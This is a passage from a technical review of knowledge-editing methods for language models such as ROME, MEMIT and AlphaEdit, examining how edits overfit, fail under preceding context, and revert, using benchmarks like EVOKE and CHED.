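| Shuffled name | Generally below 0.4 | 13.0% | 30.0% |

These rates cover half of the altered inputs, and the other half gave results within two points of them.

A different name for the same country is a serious problem for an edit, but less serious than the drift alone would suggest. ROME still succeeds on most alternative names, though they generally receive less than 0.4 of the edit. The edit is probably much stronger than the edit prompt requires, which fits Yan and colleagues' finding that edited value vectors were far longer than the originals. Failures on the shuffled names matter less in practice, because "_ia Sloven" isn't a name for Slovenia and the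 edit arguably doesn't need to apply to it.

To look for overlap between subjects, Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys closest to each CounterFact subject's key, leaving out passages that contained the subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and the closest match for the BMW Z3 was a passage that ended in "The Toyota Celica". Similar things evidently have keys that are close together.

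The damage from this overlap is harder to estimate. Yan and colleagues give a score of 3,898.8 for Jordan and Kobe Bryant, but they didn't divide it by Jordan's similarity to himself, so we can't tell from it what share of an edit to Jordan would reach Bryant. The closest match among 80 million tokens is also bound to be an extreme case. In their editing experiments, ROME left 96.1% of the related facts they tested unchanged.

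### The covariance trap

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, attribute much of the loss to C itself. They studied editing several facts about one subject together, such as Apple's chief executive and headquarters. Because the key stands for the subject, these facts all have nearly the same key, and W can't map one key to two values. MEMIT-Merge, the editor they examined, therefore optimises a single value to produce all the new answers.

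They compared two lengths, the tolerance and the deviation. The tolerance is the length of the largest random vector they could add to v* while the model still reliably gave the new answer with a probability of at least 0.9. The deviation is how far the edit's contribution moves when a question or an instruction replaces the original statement.

| Average length | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
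|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, one fact edited | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance, several facts edited together | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Deviation with C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Deviation with the identity matrix in place of C | 17.4 | 2.2 |

With several facts, the deviation exceeds the tolerance in both models. Yet the keys differ little between statement, question and instruction forms, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that C⁻¹ magnifies small differences in directions where ordinary keys rarely vary, which they call the covariance trap. The two-dimensional example shows the same effect on a small scale. The cosine similarity there is 0.965, and the share is 0.70, compared with 0.88 without C.

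The measurements support this better than the proof does. The proof assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is about zero, where K holds the edited keys and δ is the shift in the key. If so, g(k) would stay at 1 and there would be no deviation to explain. Replacing C also isn't enough on its own in Llama 3.1, where the deviation of 2.2 is still above the tolerance of 1.7.

Comparing the two lengths also gives only limited evidence, because the tolerance comes from noise in random directions, most of which has little to do with the choice between two answers. For a rank-one edit, a shift in the key moves the output along v* − Wk*, and a loss of share moves it straight back towards the old value. The model may tolerate much less movement in that direction than random noise.

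C is meant to protect other subjects, and removing it in the two-dimensional example raises the other executive's share from 0.75 to 1.20. Real keys overlap less than the keys in that example. Liu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 between different subjects in Qwen2.5. Their editor, which replaces C with the identity matrix and also computes v* from more varied prompts, scored 63.3% on unrelated facts, almost the same as MEMIT-Merge's 63.8%. C didn't help with very similar subjects. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5, and an edit crediting Elon Musk with releasing the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11 under both editors.

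Edits of a single fact stay well within the tolerance on this measure. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the model tends to give the new answer whenever the subject comes up. Their result is consistent with the failures Yan and colleagues found with single edits, because the worst of those failures came from changing the subject's name, which Liu and colleagues kept when they changed the form of the request.

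### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

So far we have taken the edited layer as given. Meng and colleagues chose middle layers based on causal tracing, and their editing results seemed to confirm the choice. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at the 18th layer. But these results were averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts the best layer for editing it.

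One study used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J stored each of 652 CounterFact facts it already knew, then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If facts have to be edited where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

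Part of that contrast probably arises because ROME works so well on its own edit prompts. It scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results when they tested paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used fine-tuning instead of ROME. They also tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the correct answer when noise hid the subject, as in causal tracing. Across all of these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

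Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that ROME amplified the signal at the edited layer 35-fold in GPT-2 XL.

Causal tracing still has value, and Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the last subject token. But these results weaken the common argument that a successful edit proves the fact was stored where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines that argument. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

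## When the edited model gives the new answer to every question about the subject

An edit can also affect too many questions. After an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer to Amazon, a model may answer "Amazon" when asked for his birth date. Zhang and colleagues call it editing overfit when an edit raises the probability of the new answer on questions that involve the subject or the relation but have a different correct answer. An overfitted model may also complete "Craig Federighi works for" with "Amazon", because that prompt involves the same relation.

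The main cause is that the objective editors share usually includes no question to which "Amazon" would be the wrong answer. Locate-then-edit methods add to the problem because words after "Cook" can't change the key, so the edited layer returns the new value for "was born in" too. Later attention layers then have to extract a birth date from a vector that the editor optimised to produce "Amazon".

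Editing methods also use this optimisation to make the new answer very probable. According to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), AlphaEdit and EMMET, another locate-then-edit method, give edited facts an average probability of 98–99%, well above what an unedited model gives the facts it recalls.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, studied the later layers of edited models. In their example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York also gives "New York" as the tower's colour. ROME doesn't change any attention weights, but it changes the vector at "Tower" that the attention layers take as input, and some attention heads at the final position then attend to that vector too much. In GPT-J, the more the attention pattern shifted, the more probable the new answer became on questions about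 the subject's other properties (correlation 0.62).

To test whether the shift in attention caused these errors, Wang and colleagues replaced the edited model's attention patterns in ten consecutive middle-to-upper layers with those recorded from the unedited model. This reduced the probability of wrongly giving the new answer by 54% on one type of question and 90% on another. Much of the error therefore depends on how strongly later layers attend to the subject, as well as on what the edited layer wrote at the subject's position.

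### The EVOKE benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called EVOKE to measure overfitting. It contains 1,489 edits that insert false facts, drawn largely from CounterFact and other existing datasets, and four tasks in which the new answer is wrong. Adapted to Tim Cook's move to Amazon, the tasks look like this:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specificity | "Tim Cook was born in the year" | 1960 |
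| Relation specificity | "Craig Federighi works for" | Apple |
| Multi-hop reasoning | "Who founded the company that Tim Cook works for?" | Jeff Bezos |
| Prefix distraction | "Tim Cook works for Amazon. Craig Federighi works for" | Apple |

For each task, EVOKE records the average probability of the new answer and of the correct answer. Its Editing Overfit Score is the share of questions on which the correct answer is more probable than the new one. A higher score is better, despite the name. The paper's formula and results fit only this reading, although its description in words suggests the reverse. For multi-hop questions, another score compares the correct answer with the one that was correct before the edit (such as Steve Jobs as a founder of Apple).

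In the 2024 results for GPT-J, ROME raised the average probability of the new answer on subject-specificity questions from 0.63% to 54.15% and lowered that of the correct answer from 6.95% to 1.80%. The score fell from 80.35 to 6.77, which means the new answer was more probable than the correct one on about 93% of these questions, compared with about 20% before the edit.

Results on multi-hop reasoning were more mixed. ROME raised the new answer's probability from 0.27% to 41.03%, but it also raised the correct answer's probability from 5.20% to 17.96%. The edited model could therefore make some use of the new fact, even though the new answer often displaced the correct one. One edit moved the town of Bhamdoun from Lebanon to Portugal. When asked for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is, the ROME-edited model answered "Portugal", then mentioned Lisbon as the capital in the next sentence.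 The model edited by plain fine-tuning just repeated "Portugal".

Prefix distraction results need more careful interpretation, because the prompt contains the new answer and can mislead even an unedited model. GPT-J scored only 64.81 before any edit and 32.57 after editing with ROME, so about half of the failures after the edit would probably have happened without it.

### Overfitting to the subject and to the relation

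Different editing methods overfit to different parts of the prompt. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the EVOKE tests on newer models. They reported the share of questions on which the new answer beats the correct one, so lower is better on those questions. The paraphrase column gives the share of rewordings on which the new answer beats the original. FT is fine-tuning without a limit on the weight changes.

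| Model and editor | Paraphrases: new answer beats original | Other questions about the subject: new answer beats correct | Same relation, other subjects: new answer beats correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), unedited | 8.5% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| FT | 98.7% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| MEND | 77.6% | 26.0% | 60.1% |
| ROME | 99.2% | 57.4% | 15.5% |
| MEMIT | 99.4% | 72.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion), unedited | 13.0% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
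| FT | 98.2% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| MEND | 90.2% | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| ROME | 98.6% | 67.3% | 18.4% |
| MEMIT | 99.2% | 75.3% | 18.6% |

ROME and MEMIT overfit mainly to the subject. They attach the change to the subject's key, so the edit mostly doesn't affect questions about other subjects, such as Craig Federighi. Fine-tuning and MEND train the model to map the whole prompt to the new answer, so either the subject or the relation alone can then trigger that answer. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast on GPT-J in 2024. ROME lowered the relation-specificity score only from 84.28 to 79.64, while fine-tuning lowered it to 9.74.

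### Tests of general remedies

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model has fitted a few training examples too closely. Zhang and colleagues tried four of the standard ways to prevent it when editing models.

They first limited how far each weight could move during fine-tuning. On GPT-J, this kept the relation-specificity score at 80.24, but the new answer scored higher than the original on only 45.4% of paraphrases, compared with 97.7% without a limit. Relaxing the limit improved paraphrase scores but increased overfitting, which was pronounced by the time the paraphrase score was satisfactory.

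Editing many facts at once made little difference to MEMIT, although it gives the editor more examples. As the batch grew, paraphrase scores and most overfit scores fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the facts are independent, so a thousand edits about other people add no information about Tim Cook.

Spreading the change over more layers looked more promising on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEMIT overfitted less to the subject than ROME on both models, and giving it more layers tended to reduce overfitting further, though paraphrase scores fell slightly. But MEMIT overfitted more than ROME on Llama 2, where its subject-specificity score was 23.36 and ROME's was 45.63, and on both of the newer models in the table above. Some other difference between these models or their settings evidently matters more than the number of layers.

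The fourth remedy was data augmentation, and its effect depended on which data Zhang and colleagues added. MEMIT normally searches for its value using the edit prompt and five copies of it with random text in front. In one version, the researchers used five paraphrases with random text in front instead. In another, they added five facts about the subject's other properties to the search.

Adding paraphrases to the optimisation made MEMIT worse on every task except the paraphrase test. This makes sense because paraphrases all pair a different wording with the same answer. "Tim Cook works for Amazon" and "Tim Cook is an employee of Amazon" both fit the rule "say 'Amazon' whenever Tim Cook comes up", so adding the second doesn't steer the optimisation away from that rule. It may even train the model to ignore the words around the subject.

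A fact such as "Tim Cook was born in 1960" does contradict the rule. Adding such facts improved all four overfit scores. The added facts have the same form as the subject specificity questions, which probably explains part of the gain on that task but can't easily explain the gains on the other three.

The extra facts helped when they were used in the search for a single edit, but separate edits to the same subject can make results worse. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that, with the total number of edits held constant, MEMIT performed worse on GPT-J when each subject received two or three edits than when it received one.

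### Why a high paraphrase score can mislead

A model that answers "Amazon" to every question about Tim Cook would pass every paraphrase test of an edit linking him to Amazon. Wang and colleagues criticise standard evaluations because an editor can score highly on them by recognising the subject and ignoring the relation.

In their own results on 1,683 facts, ROME-edited GPT-J preferred the new answer to the original on 99.6% of paraphrases. But when the question was about another property of the same subject, it preferred the correct answer to the new one in only 11.9% of cases, down from 79.7% before the edit. For many facts, the model seems to have learned to associate the subject with the new answer regardless of the question, such as the Eiffel Tower with New York. Paraphrases alone can't distinguish this from learning that the tower is in New York. The comparison is less direct in EVOKE,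 because its paraphrases and its subject-specificity questions apparently belong to different edits.

Efforts to reduce overfitting also tend to lower the paraphrase score. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty on excessive attention to the subject, ROME's score on the subject's other properties rose from 11.9% to 27.8%, while its paraphrase score fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. Overfitting may have produced some of the lost points, but the penalty may also have weakened the edit. Most researchers would accept the lower paraphrase score in return for the gain on other properties, but the penalised edit would rank lower in an evaluation that didn't test those properties.

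A low rate of overfitting can be just as misleading. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that proposes a gated editing method, also reports tests of another method, GRACE. GRACE left the correct answer ahead of the new one on 93.0% of subject-specificity questions with Llama 3.1, but it produced the new answer on only 1.0% of CounterFact rewordings. It avoided overfitting largely because its edits hardly applied beyond the edit prompt. Paraphrases and questions about the subject's other properties therefore have to be scored together.

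Paraphrase scores also depend on how success is measured. Zhong and colleagues counted a paraphrase as a success only if the new answer was the most probable one, and MEMIT succeeded by that measure on 52.3% of CounterFact paraphrases with Llama 3.1. MEMIT scored 99.4% on the same family of models in the EVOKE results, which compare the new answer only with the original. An edit can therefore make "Amazon" too likely an answer to questions about Cook's birth but still not likely enough for some questions about his employer.

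### What the edit prompt leaves open

Ye and colleagues argue that fitting the edit prompt, however well, doesn't determine how the model behaves on other questions. Let p be the distribution of texts that the edit specifies, and P the edited model's distribution. The fit is perfect when KL(p‖P), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, equals 0. But a question z that doesn't appear in the edit has p(z) = 0, so even a perfect fit doesn't constrain the model's answer to z. Infinitely many models fit "Tim Cook works for Amazon" equally well, including one that answers "Amazon" to every question about Cook.

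The original model and the details of the editing algorithm determine which of these models results. Fitting the edit prompt can't rule out overfitting, but this doesn't show that overfitting is likely. The same is true of any learning from a few examples, yet people still expect a well-trained model to generalise sensibly.

Ye and colleagues' experiment with the learning rate is more informative. Most locate-then-edit methods follow ROME and MEMIT: they search for the new vector in large steps, using a learning rate of 0.5, and shrink the result if it becomes too long. On Llama 3.1, this produced vectors whose lengths were well outside the model's normal range, even after they were shrunk. When Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.01 and allowed up to 100 steps instead of 25, the lengths returned to the normal range.

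Lowering MEMIT's learning rate also reduced overfitting. With this change, MEMIT outperformed Learn the Inference, a more elaborate method that Zhang and colleagues had designed to reduce overfitting, on every measure in the comparison. Some of the overfitting that researchers had attributed to the locate-then-edit approach itself probably came from a learning rate they hadn't examined. The comparison covers only one model, so we can't tell from it how much of the overfitting in other models has the same cause.

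Ye and colleagues also questioned whether tests like EVOKE reflect how people use current models. EVOKE scores answers as direct continuations of a text, whereas chat models learn to work through problems in conversation. So they asked edited models EVOKE's multi-hop questions as ordinary user messages, with no instruction to reason step by step. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each answer from 0 to 5 on whether it used the new fact correctly, and they rescaled the average to a score out of 100. On 100 answers that people also graded, its grades agreed closely with theirs (a correlation of 0.88).

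Qwen3.5 scored 65.8 after ROME edits and 6.4 without them. In one case, after a MEMIT edit placed a German railway station in Switzerland, the model correctly listed Switzerland's four official languages. Most answers received either the top grade or zero. For ROME, 56.7% received the top grade and 24.2% received zero. Answers received zero if they used the original fact, rejected the new one or were empty. In about 81% of the correct answers, the edited model first stated the new fact and then worked out the rest.

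These results show that an overfitted edit can still support correct reasoning, but the contrast with the older, standard test is smaller than it first appears. For the same edits, the new answer beat the correct one on only 30.2% of that test's multi-hop questions. Ye and colleagues also conclude that more capable models reason better with edits, which their scores support more clearly for MEMIT than for fine-tuning. Across four models of increasing capability, MEMIT's scores rose from 47.4 to 60.8, while fine-tuning's were 33.0, 17.8, 16.6 and 49.6.

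Ye and colleagues used the chat test only for multi-hop questions, not for the subject-specificity questions, so their results don't show how often an edited chat model would answer "Amazon" when a user asks for Tim Cook's date of birth.

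## Sentences and passages placed before the question

An edit can fail on its own prompt when another sentence comes first, even if that sentence doesn't contradict the edit. Park and colleagues tested a model edited to give Amazon as Tim Cook's employer. When they put "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" before the edit prompt "Tim Cook, who works for", the model went back to "Apple", although the question makes no claim about Cook's employer. The edit failed here even though it can make "Amazon" the answer to questions about Cook's birth.

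Such a sentence can shift the key at "Cook", so that the prompt receives a smaller share of the edit. Later attention layers can also move information from "iPhone" directly to the final position. The edit changed what one layer returns for Cook's key but left intact the association between the iPhone and Apple, which still makes "Apple" more likely. Even a model that answers "Amazon" may mention Apple a few words later because the text is about Apple's products.

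### How the CHED benchmark chooses its distractions

Park and colleagues built CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) to measure this effect on CounterFact's edits. For each fact, they collected the entities that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the original answer or the new answer. They call these entities hop words, and "iPhone" is one for Apple. They removed addresses, numbers, symbols and any names already in the fact, which left about 4.3 million hop words for 21,782 facts. Only 117,894 of these were distinct, because general terms recur often. "English" appears 10,664 times, while "Magic Johnson", a hop word for Michael Jordan, appears once.

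Rare hop words lowered edit success far more than common ones. In a trial with 1,000 MEMIT edits on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the success rate was 90.9% with no text before the edit prompt. It fell to 72.7% when the prompt followed sentences built around the original answer's five rarest hop words, and to 88.0% when it followed sentences built around the five most common.

CHED takes the ten rarest hop words for an entity and keeps the five whose BERT embeddings (vectors from an older language model) have the highest cosine similarity to the entity's. Park and colleagues compared six selection rules on 5,000 samples, and this one lowered success the most, to 69.1%. Picking hop words at random lowered it to 71.7%, so the exact rule seems to matter little as long as it avoids the most common words.

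GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words for each selected hop word. The sentence had to lead smoothly into the edit prompt, and it couldn't contain the subject, the original answer or the new answer unless the hop word itself contained them. This produced 314,385 sentences, up to five for each of the three entities in a fact. Another 326,730 sentences name the subject, the original answer or the new answer directly.

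Some of these sentences don't relate to the original answer as intended. For example, one record changes the origin of the metal band Anaal Nathrakh from Birmingham to Philadelphia. Birmingham's hop words include Yvonne Mosquito, a politician from the city, but GPT-4o mini wrote that she first appeared in documentaries about tropical diseases. GPT-4o mini also rated how naturally the edit prompt followed each sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sentences with a hop word of the original answer averaged 3.3.

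The quality of the sentence may not matter much, though. When Park and colleagues put the hop word alone before the edit prompt, success fell to 73.2%, almost the same as with full sentences.

### Scores after 1,000 edits

For the main test, each editing method made 1,000 edits to Llama 3. An edit counted as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and did not mention the original one.

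| Text before the edit prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | PMET | EMMET | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 79.1% | 94.2% | 73.7% |
| Sentence naming the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 67.8% | 93.5% | 69.4% |
| Sentence naming the original answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 36.0% | 78.0% | 67.0% |
| Sentence naming the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 85.2% | 95.3% | 69.6% |
| Hop word of the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 65.7% | 92.5% | 67.1% |
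| Hop word of the original answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 57.6% | 90.5% | 63.7% |
| Hop word of the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 76.3% | 93.4% | 65.8% |

A sentence that names the original answer cuts MEMIT's success roughly in half. Some of these sentences nearly contradict the edit. For an edit that makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, for example, CHED uses a sentence about someone who impressed everyone at basketball in high school. Sentences with hop words are a better test of text that is merely related, and hop words of the original answer lowered MEMIT's success by 18.2 points. Results were similar on Mistral (7 billion parameters) and GPT-J. When the sentence named the original answer, MEMIT scored 50.5% on Mistral and 48.9% on GPT-J. When it contained a hop word of the original answer, the scores were 71.0% and 69.3%.

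When a sentence naming the new answer comes before the question, the model edited with MEMIT scores 93.6%, and the unedited model scores 40.1%. The unedited model connects Tim Cook with Amazon only because "Amazon" has just appeared in the text, so some of the edited model's success in this condition may also come from copying.

The same 40.1% also gives some indication of how well unedited facts withstand distraction, since it is how often the unedited model gave a false answer and left out the true one after a single mention of the false answer. MEMIT's edits did somewhat worse, failing 53.6% of the time after a mention of the original answer. The comparison is rough, because the unedited model may never have known many of CounterFact's obscure facts, and because an edit also fails if the output contains both answers or neither. A fairer test would select facts that the unedited model knows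 and distract it from those in the same way. Without such a test, it's hard to tell how much of the fragility comes from editing.

Context seems to affect EMMET's edits least, but those edits badly damaged the model. Its average score on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9 to 7.4, whereas MEMIT's edits lowered it only to 47.1. Context also has little effect on FT-M, whose edits lowered the same average to 16.6 and made the model's output highly repetitive. A model that produces the new answer almost regardless of the text before it will look robust on CHED, just as an overfitted model looks good on paraphrases.

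### Answers that begin correctly and mention Apple later

The 50-token rule doesn't distinguish a model that answers "Apple" from one that answers "Amazon" and mentions Apple two sentences later. When Park and colleagues applied the rule to only the first 10 tokens in another experiment, MEMIT's success after a hop word of the original answer was 86.5% instead of 72.7%. If the two experiments otherwise used the same edits and sentences, the model must have begun with the new answer and brought up the original between the 11th and 50th tokens in at least 13.8% of cases. That is about half of the failures under the 50-token rule.

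Only some of these later mentions undo the edit. In an example from Park and colleagues, a model edited to place the city of Melilla in Europe wrote "Europe", then called Melilla the northernmost city in Africa. Another edit changed Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch. The model answered "Dutch" and added that Lespert had a good understanding of French, which counts as a failure even though it is compatible with the edit.

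A sentence that names the original answer makes the model more likely to mention that answer, because the model tends to stay on topic. The scores of 72.7% and especially 46.4% therefore probably make the edits look more fragile than they are.

### Random words and text from the user

Any text before the prompt might disturb an edit, whatever it is about. To check this, Park and colleagues replaced the hop words with random words and, in another version, replaced whole sentences with random ones. They also compared placing the text directly before the edit prompt with placing it in a user's chat message. In the chat version, the user might write "The new iPhone case I bought has a design that I really like", and the model has to continue an assistant reply that begins with "Tim Cook is employed by".

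These are MEMIT's scores on Llama 3 for hop words of the original answer, all under the 10-token rule:

| Text before the edit prompt | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| CHED sentence with the hop word | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Random word in place of the hop word | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

Park and colleagues conclude that the hop words are the main source of distraction. The results support this well for user messages, where replacing the hop word with a random one recovers 11.3 of the 13.5 points that separate CHED sentences from random sentences. In plain text, the replacement recovers only 1.7 of 5.9 points. It also raises the average probability of the new answer from 63.9% to 67.1% in user messages, but lowers it slightly in plain text, from 70.6% to 70.0%.

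Yet rare and common hop words gave very different results in plain text under the 50-token rule (72.7% and 88.0%). One possible explanation for both findings is that, in plain text, a hop word has little effect on the model's immediate answer but makes the model more likely to bring up the original answer afterwards. The random-word test with 50 tokens would help settle the matter, but Park and colleagues don't report it.

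Moving the hop-word sentence into a user message lowered MEMIT's score by 12.6 points. PMET lost a similar amount, falling from 66.0% to 54.2%, while EMMET lost only 2.0 points. But MEMIT also lost 5.0 points when the user's message was a random sentence, so the chat format probably accounts for part of the drop. Only hop words of the original answer became much more disruptive in the user's message. Moving hop words of the subject and of the new answer there lowered the score by 4.6 and 3.3 points, about as much as moving random sentences did.

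Park and colleagues speculate that training on user preferences makes models attend too closely to what users write. The editing procedure may also contribute, because if the editor computed its weight change from plain text, without the markers that separate user and assistant, the chat format could shift the key before the user mentions iPhones. The chat test is also less natural than it looks, since a real user would ask where Cook works rather than wait for the assistant to begin a sentence about him.

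### What the attention weights can show

If "iPhone" makes the model revert to "Apple", the model should attend to "iPhone" while producing its answer. Park and colleagues measured attention from the final position at the last step of generating the answer, averaged over all layers and attention heads. Their score is the share of sentences in which the hop word received more attention than any other word.

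| Llama 3 | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, hop word of the original answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Unedited, hop word of the new answer | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Unedited, random word | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| After MEMIT, hop word of the original answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| After MEMIT, hop word of the new answer | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Park and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 0.21, because a hop word makes up about 3 of a sentence's 14 tokens on average. The random-word scores are a better baseline because attention to a hop word is summed over its tokens, which favours long names. Even random words score about twice the chance level in plain text. Hop words still score well above random words, and the scores are higher in user messages, where edits fail more often.

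However, a word that gets more attention doesn't always do more harm. Hop words of the new answer receive more attention than those of the original answer, yet they lower MEMIT's score by only 2.9 points in the main test. An attention weight measures how much the model draws on a token's vector, but not which answer that vector supports. Averaging over every layer and head can also hide a few heads that account for most of the effect.

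The CHED experiments show that models attend to hop words, but not that this attention causes the failures. To test for cause, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by blocking attention from the final position to "iPhone" and checking whether "Amazon" returns. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject in unedited models, but the CHED experiments include no comparable intervention.

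### AlphaEdit's higher scores on CHED

The original CHED experiments didn't include AlphaEdit. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), which proposes a new editing method, later tested AlphaEdit and MEMIT on CHED's sentences, again with 1,000 edits on Llama 3. The scores without preceding text come from the paper's main CounterFact experiment.

| Text before the edit prompt | MEMIT, original test | MEMIT, later test | AlphaEdit, later test |
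|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 76.2% | 97.3% |
| Sentence naming the original answer | 46.4% | 73.6% | 88.6% |
| Hop word of the original answer | 72.7% | 70.4% | 87.9% |

MEMIT's scores differ so much between the two tests that AlphaEdit's scores can't be compared with the original results. In their main experiment, Park, Kim and Jo counted an edit as successful if every token of the new answer was the most probable one under teacher forcing, regardless of what the model might write afterwards. They don't specify a different rule for CHED, so the same one probably applies there. They also used only facts that the unedited model already knew and made the edits in successive batches of 100. Their version of MEMIT changed five layers, compared with one in the original CHED experiments.

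In the later test, a sentence naming the original answer lowers MEMIT's score by only 2.6 points, compared with 44.5 in the original test. The other differences between the tests may explain some of the gap, but it fits the suspicion that many failures in the original test were mentions of the original answer later in the text.

Within the later test, AlphaEdit loses 9.4 points after a hop word of the original answer and MEMIT loses 5.8, so AlphaEdit scores higher because it starts higher, not because it resists context better. AlphaEdit also preserved only 31.0% of the answers about neighbouring subjects, and some of its apparent robustness may come from overfitting.

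### Retrieved passages and other longer contexts

Many applications search a collection of documents and put the retrieved passages before the user's question. CHED's sentences are too short to represent such passages. Ma and colleagues ran the closest test, but they removed the original answer from the Wikipedia profiles they put before the question. A real search would return the profile with the answer still in it. An article about Tim Cook, for example, names Apple in almost every paragraph.

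Nobody seems to have measured how often the original answer returns when ordinary search results are placed before a question about an edited fact. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, deal with distractors in questions that take several steps to answer. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines how edited models weigh external documents against their own memory, but only for unedited facts.

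A model can also supply the distracting context itself. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a test that requires the model to elaborate on the subject before choosing between the original and the new answer. A model that has just written a paragraph about Tim Cook's career will probably have mentioned several of Apple's hop words. The test varies the order of the two options and of the instructions, so that a preference for whichever comes first doesn't decide the result. The paper calls the test highly adversarial because it offers the original answer as an option.

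Text placed before the question can also help a model recall an edited fact. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies edits that train a model on running text instead of a single short prompt. The model learns each fact as a continuation of the text before it, so it may fail to recall the fact when asked about it without that text. Facts near the end of the passage are affected most because they have the most text before them. Putting this preceding text before the question made the correct answer more probable, even though the researchers had checked that the text didn't contain the answer.

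## Where the original answer survives inside the edited network

When a model edited to answer "Amazon" goes back to "Apple" after a sentence about the iPhone, later layers, which locate-then-edit methods leave unchanged, may still be adding the original answer to the residual stream. The word may also come from the prompt, if it mentions Apple. Researchers have tried to tell these sources apart by looking inside edited models.

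### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial when the edited model f′ gives the new answer to a prompt x but returns to the original answer once a certain text a comes first:

f′(x) = o* and f′(a ⊕ x) = o

Here ⊕ joins two texts. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited Llama 3 completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but answers "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the prompt.

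They use three kinds of prefix. For the edit to Tim Cook's employer, these would be a Wikipedia summary of Apple (at most three sentences), the word "Apple" repeated several times, and a question such as "Does Tim Cook work for Apple?". All three normally contain the original answer, whereas CHED's hop-word sentences generally do not.

The table gives results for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on facts from CounterFact. Efficacy is the usual comparison without a prefix, and the other columns show how often the model returned the original answer. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

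| Editor | Efficacy (Wikipedia cases) | Reversion after Wikipedia summary | Reversion after repetition | Reversion after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 49.45% | 30.68% | 29.07% |
| MEND | 98.31% | 35.16% | 34.47% | 33.73% |
| ROME | 100% | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
| PMET | 94.92% | 70.33% | 66.67% | 39.29% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |

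AlphaEdit has perfect efficacy, but after a Wikipedia summary the edited model returns the original answer in 72.53% of cases. A larger model doesn't solve the problem. With the same kind of context, MEMIT's edits reverted in 34.52% of cases in Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and in 74.21% with 14 billion, though the two models were tested on different sets of cases.

### Which cases the rates cover

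The test set contains only cases where an edit had already failed, so these percentages don't show how often edits revert in general. Xie and colleagues began with facts that the unedited model answered correctly. They edited each one with ROME, tried the prefixes, and kept only the cases where the original answer came back. They then did the same with MEMIT and MEND and combined the three sets. The paper describes this selection in an appendix but doesn't report how many cases it removed.

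The rate among all edits could therefore be much lower. Every reversion rate in the Wikipedia column is a multiple of 1/91, so AlphaEdit's 72.53% is probably 66 of 91 prompts. If those 91 were all that remained of 1,000 prompts, AlphaEdit's known reversions would be 6.6% of the total, plus any among the 909 discarded prompts.

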